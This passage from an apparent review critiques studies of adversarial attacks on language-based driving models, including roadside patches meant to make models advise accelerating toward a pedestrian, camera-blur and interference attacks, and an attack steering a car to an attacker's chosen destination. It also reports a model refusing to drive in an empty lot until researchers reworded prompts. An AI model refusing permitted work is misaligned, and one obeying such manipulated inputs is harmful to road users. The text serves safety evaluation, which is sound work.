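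The closed-loop reasoning figures are less reliable because the main text gives success rates of 48 to 62 percent for Alpamayo1, while an appendix gives 78 to 90 percent for what appears to be the same setting.

In the open-loop test, removing stray characters from the text and correcting words against a short list before the text reached the model reduced the overall reasoning success rate from 83.6 to 42.8 percent. The study describes no safety layer that could override the planned path.

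### Unsafe advice about a pedestrian

In *ReasonBreak*, the attacker needs access to the model's text input. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only change a roadside advertisement. It tests three language-based driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right into a concrete barrier.

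The models gave the unsafe advice in 73.5 to 76.0 percent of frames with a patch and 3.8 to 6.3 percent of frames without one. Fernandez and colleagues call the experiments closed-loop, but they report only frame-by-frame advice and descriptions, not collisions, violations or completed routes. The study therefore can't show whether the bad advice affected the driving. It also doesn't include a separate safety system, such as emergency braking, that might have stopped the car for the pedestrian.

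The models repeated the bad advice in 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. The frames were taken half a second apart, so this would be more than three seconds, long enough for a car at 30 km/h to travel 25 metres.

The stated timings are slightly inconsistent. The bus-shelter patch becomes visible at about 30 metres, and a car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, enough for about seven frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12 frames per approach. The billboard scenario, with a patch visible from 80 metres at 85 km/h, has the same problem. Either the cars drove more slowly than stated or the frames were closer together, and either would change how long a driver or an emergency brake had to respond.

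The results also suggest that detecting a danger isn't enough to prevent unsafe advice. With the patch in place, LeapVAD's descriptions mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 percent of frames, but it produced the unsafe advice in 68.4 percent. These add up to 116.6 percent, so both happened in at least 16.6 percent of frames. The count of mentions is rough because the team searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian", which would also count a sentence like "there are no pedestrians ahead".

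*Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes a test still further from driving, which altered recorded driving videos and measured how many words a model's answers before and after the change had in common. The attack succeeded on up to 96.5 percent of videos for a general-purpose model and on about 47 percent for Dolphins.

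Word overlap is a poor measure of danger. Bin Jahlan and colleagues give "slow down" and "reduce speed" as two ways of expressing the same instruction, yet the phrases share no words. "The car should stop" and "the car should not stop" have opposite meanings but share four of their five distinct words.

### Models that fail without an attack

*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is a closed-loop benchmark that includes two of the three models from the patch study, Dolphins and OmniDrive. These models produce text or other high-level output that a car can't follow directly, so the benchmark adds a general-purpose language model to convert the output into steering, throttle and brake commands. The team tested four driving models on the 220 Bench2Drive routes, ten times each.

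The best combination completed 12.99 percent of the routes without a violation. Dolphins completed at most 10 percent, although in the patch study it gave the unsafe advice in only 3.8 percent of frames without a patch. The two studies used different scenes and defined errors differently, but they suggest that a model can give mostly acceptable advice and still drive badly.

Some of the failures come from the added translator. With the same method of choosing commands, Dolphins succeeded on 10.00 percent of routes with one translator and 2.73 percent with another. An attack on this setup could change the driving by causing errors in either Dolphins or the translator, and the final score would not show which.

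The benchmark also has 220 "threat scenarios", which test hostile traffic as defined here and contain no altered inputs. A generator builds dangerous traffic scenes from the driving model's own descriptions of what matters in a scene. The largest fall in the success rate was from 12.99 to 9.87 percent. The car already failed on about 87 percent of ordinary routes, so an attack had little room to show an effect.

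The threat results have a more serious problem. In all 16 combinations of driving model, translator and method, the driving score under threat equals the ordinary score reduced by a whole-number percentage, to within rounding. For example, 43.75 falls by 24 percent to 33.25, and 39.41 falls by 22 percent to 30.74. Separate sets of simulated drives would almost never produce this pattern. The text also gives the average fall as 26.1 percent, but the average in the table is about 13 percent. Until Zhang and colleagues publish the results of individual runs, these figures are not good evidence of how much the scenarios affected driving.

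The team also ran the models on two small robots that followed lanes in an indoor test area. OmniDrive averaged 82 percent on one robot and 86 percent on the other. These routes were much simpler, and again nobody attacked the sensors. Zhang and colleagues do not report an open-loop version of either test or describe a safety layer.

*DrivingBench* (2026) tested whether general-purpose models could drive a full-size car, a Toyota Corolla. GPT-6 Astra refused to drive in an empty parking lot until the researchers reframed the task and repeatedly revised their prompt. Anyone testing attacks on such a system will need enough runs without an attack to tell an ordinary refusal from a successful attempt to strand the car.

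### Can a better open-loop score make a car safer?

Open-loop and closed-loop results can diverge widely, as training experiments without sensor attacks show. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained UniAD further on generated dangerous scenes. On recorded scenes of this kind, the distance between UniAD's planned position and the reference position three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres. But in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with frontal, side and stationary hazards, its collision rate fell only from 66.7 to 65.2 percent. It hit stationary obstacles less often but had slightly more frontal and side collisions.

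Even two open-loop measures can give conflicting results, as they did for SparseDrive, another end-to-end model. After the same kind of training, the average distance between its planned paths and the reference rose from 1.97 to 2.39 metres, but the paths led to fewer collisions. A path can differ from the recorded one and still be safe, because there is often more than one good way to avoid a hazard.

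*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared several sets of dangerous training scenes for a planner called DiffusionDrive, and their ranking changed between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In the open-loop test, three existing kinds of training scene gave better results than the paper's own. In the closed-loop test, the paper's scenes gave the lowest collision rate, 19.2 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for scenes built from fixed rules and 38.8 percent for hostile scenes not aimed at any particular planner.

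Open-loop and closed-loop results do not always disagree. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five end-to-end models on varied scenes rebuilt from real traffic, and UniAD and VAD did well in both settings. It suggests that open-loop tests are more informative when the scenes are difficult and diverse. This agrees with the earlier finding that recordings from angled cameras made offline scores much more useful. An attack test could therefore use difficult recordings to screen designs with less effort, but the SimLingo results show the risk of discarding an attack like NCF before testing it in closed loop.

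### What a safety layer changes

A deployed car may have protection outside the main network, such as a separate emergency brake or a rule that limits what the network can command. Of the attack studies described here, only the one by Sahu and colleagues tested a model with this kind of protection. They compared Transfuser with Interfuser, whose safety controller limits its driving commands.

Both models drove one 1,130-metre route in CARLA with heavy traffic. The three attacks simulated blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and digital changes that make nonexistent objects appear. They affected only the cameras, not the other sensors. The table gives the driving scores for the blur attack.

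| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in 4 | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Across all 18 settings of the three attacks, Transfuser's score averaged about 35, down from 100 without an attack. Interfuser's averaged about 57, down from 74. Sahu and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to the safety controller. That is plausible, but the two networks also differ in other ways. Testing Interfuser with the controller switched off would separate the two explanations. Even with the controller, Interfuser covered only 9 percent of the route under continuous blur.

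Interfuser's low starting score makes the attacks look less harmful than they were. Without an attack, it broke no rules but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74 percent of the route. Under attack, it finished the route in 16 of the 18 settings and broke at least one rule in 15. Five settings scored 70, the score for completing the route and running one red light. In those settings, the score fell only four points, from 74 to 70, although the car went from breaking no rules to running a red light.

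The scores match exact products of the penalty factors, which suggests one run per setting. Some results are erratic. Under the strongest electromagnetic interference, Transfuser hardly moved when every frame was affected, scored a perfect 100 when one frame in four was affected, and scored 21.6 when one in 11 was. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether the strips cover something important. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, and only repeated runs could distinguish the two explanations. Sahu and colleagues did not run an open-loop version, so we can't tell from the study whether a score on recorded frames would have predicted these results.

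A layer designed to prevent crashes may not stop every attack. The attack in *Beyond Crash* is meant to take the car to a destination the attacker chooses while the car appears to drive normally. That driving would not trigger an emergency brake, and a test that counted only collisions would miss the attack.

Sahu and colleagues propose a different protection, a small network that detects attacks by comparing the views from three cameras at two moments in time. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but only 1,780 of them were free of attacks, so the 95 percent upper limit on the false alarm rate is still about 0.2 percent. At 20 frames a second, a rate that high would produce a false alarm about every 24 seconds, which is too often if each one makes the car pull over. The team has tested the detector only on recorded images, against attackers who did not know about it, and has not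 yet connected it to a controller that could bring the car to a safe stop.
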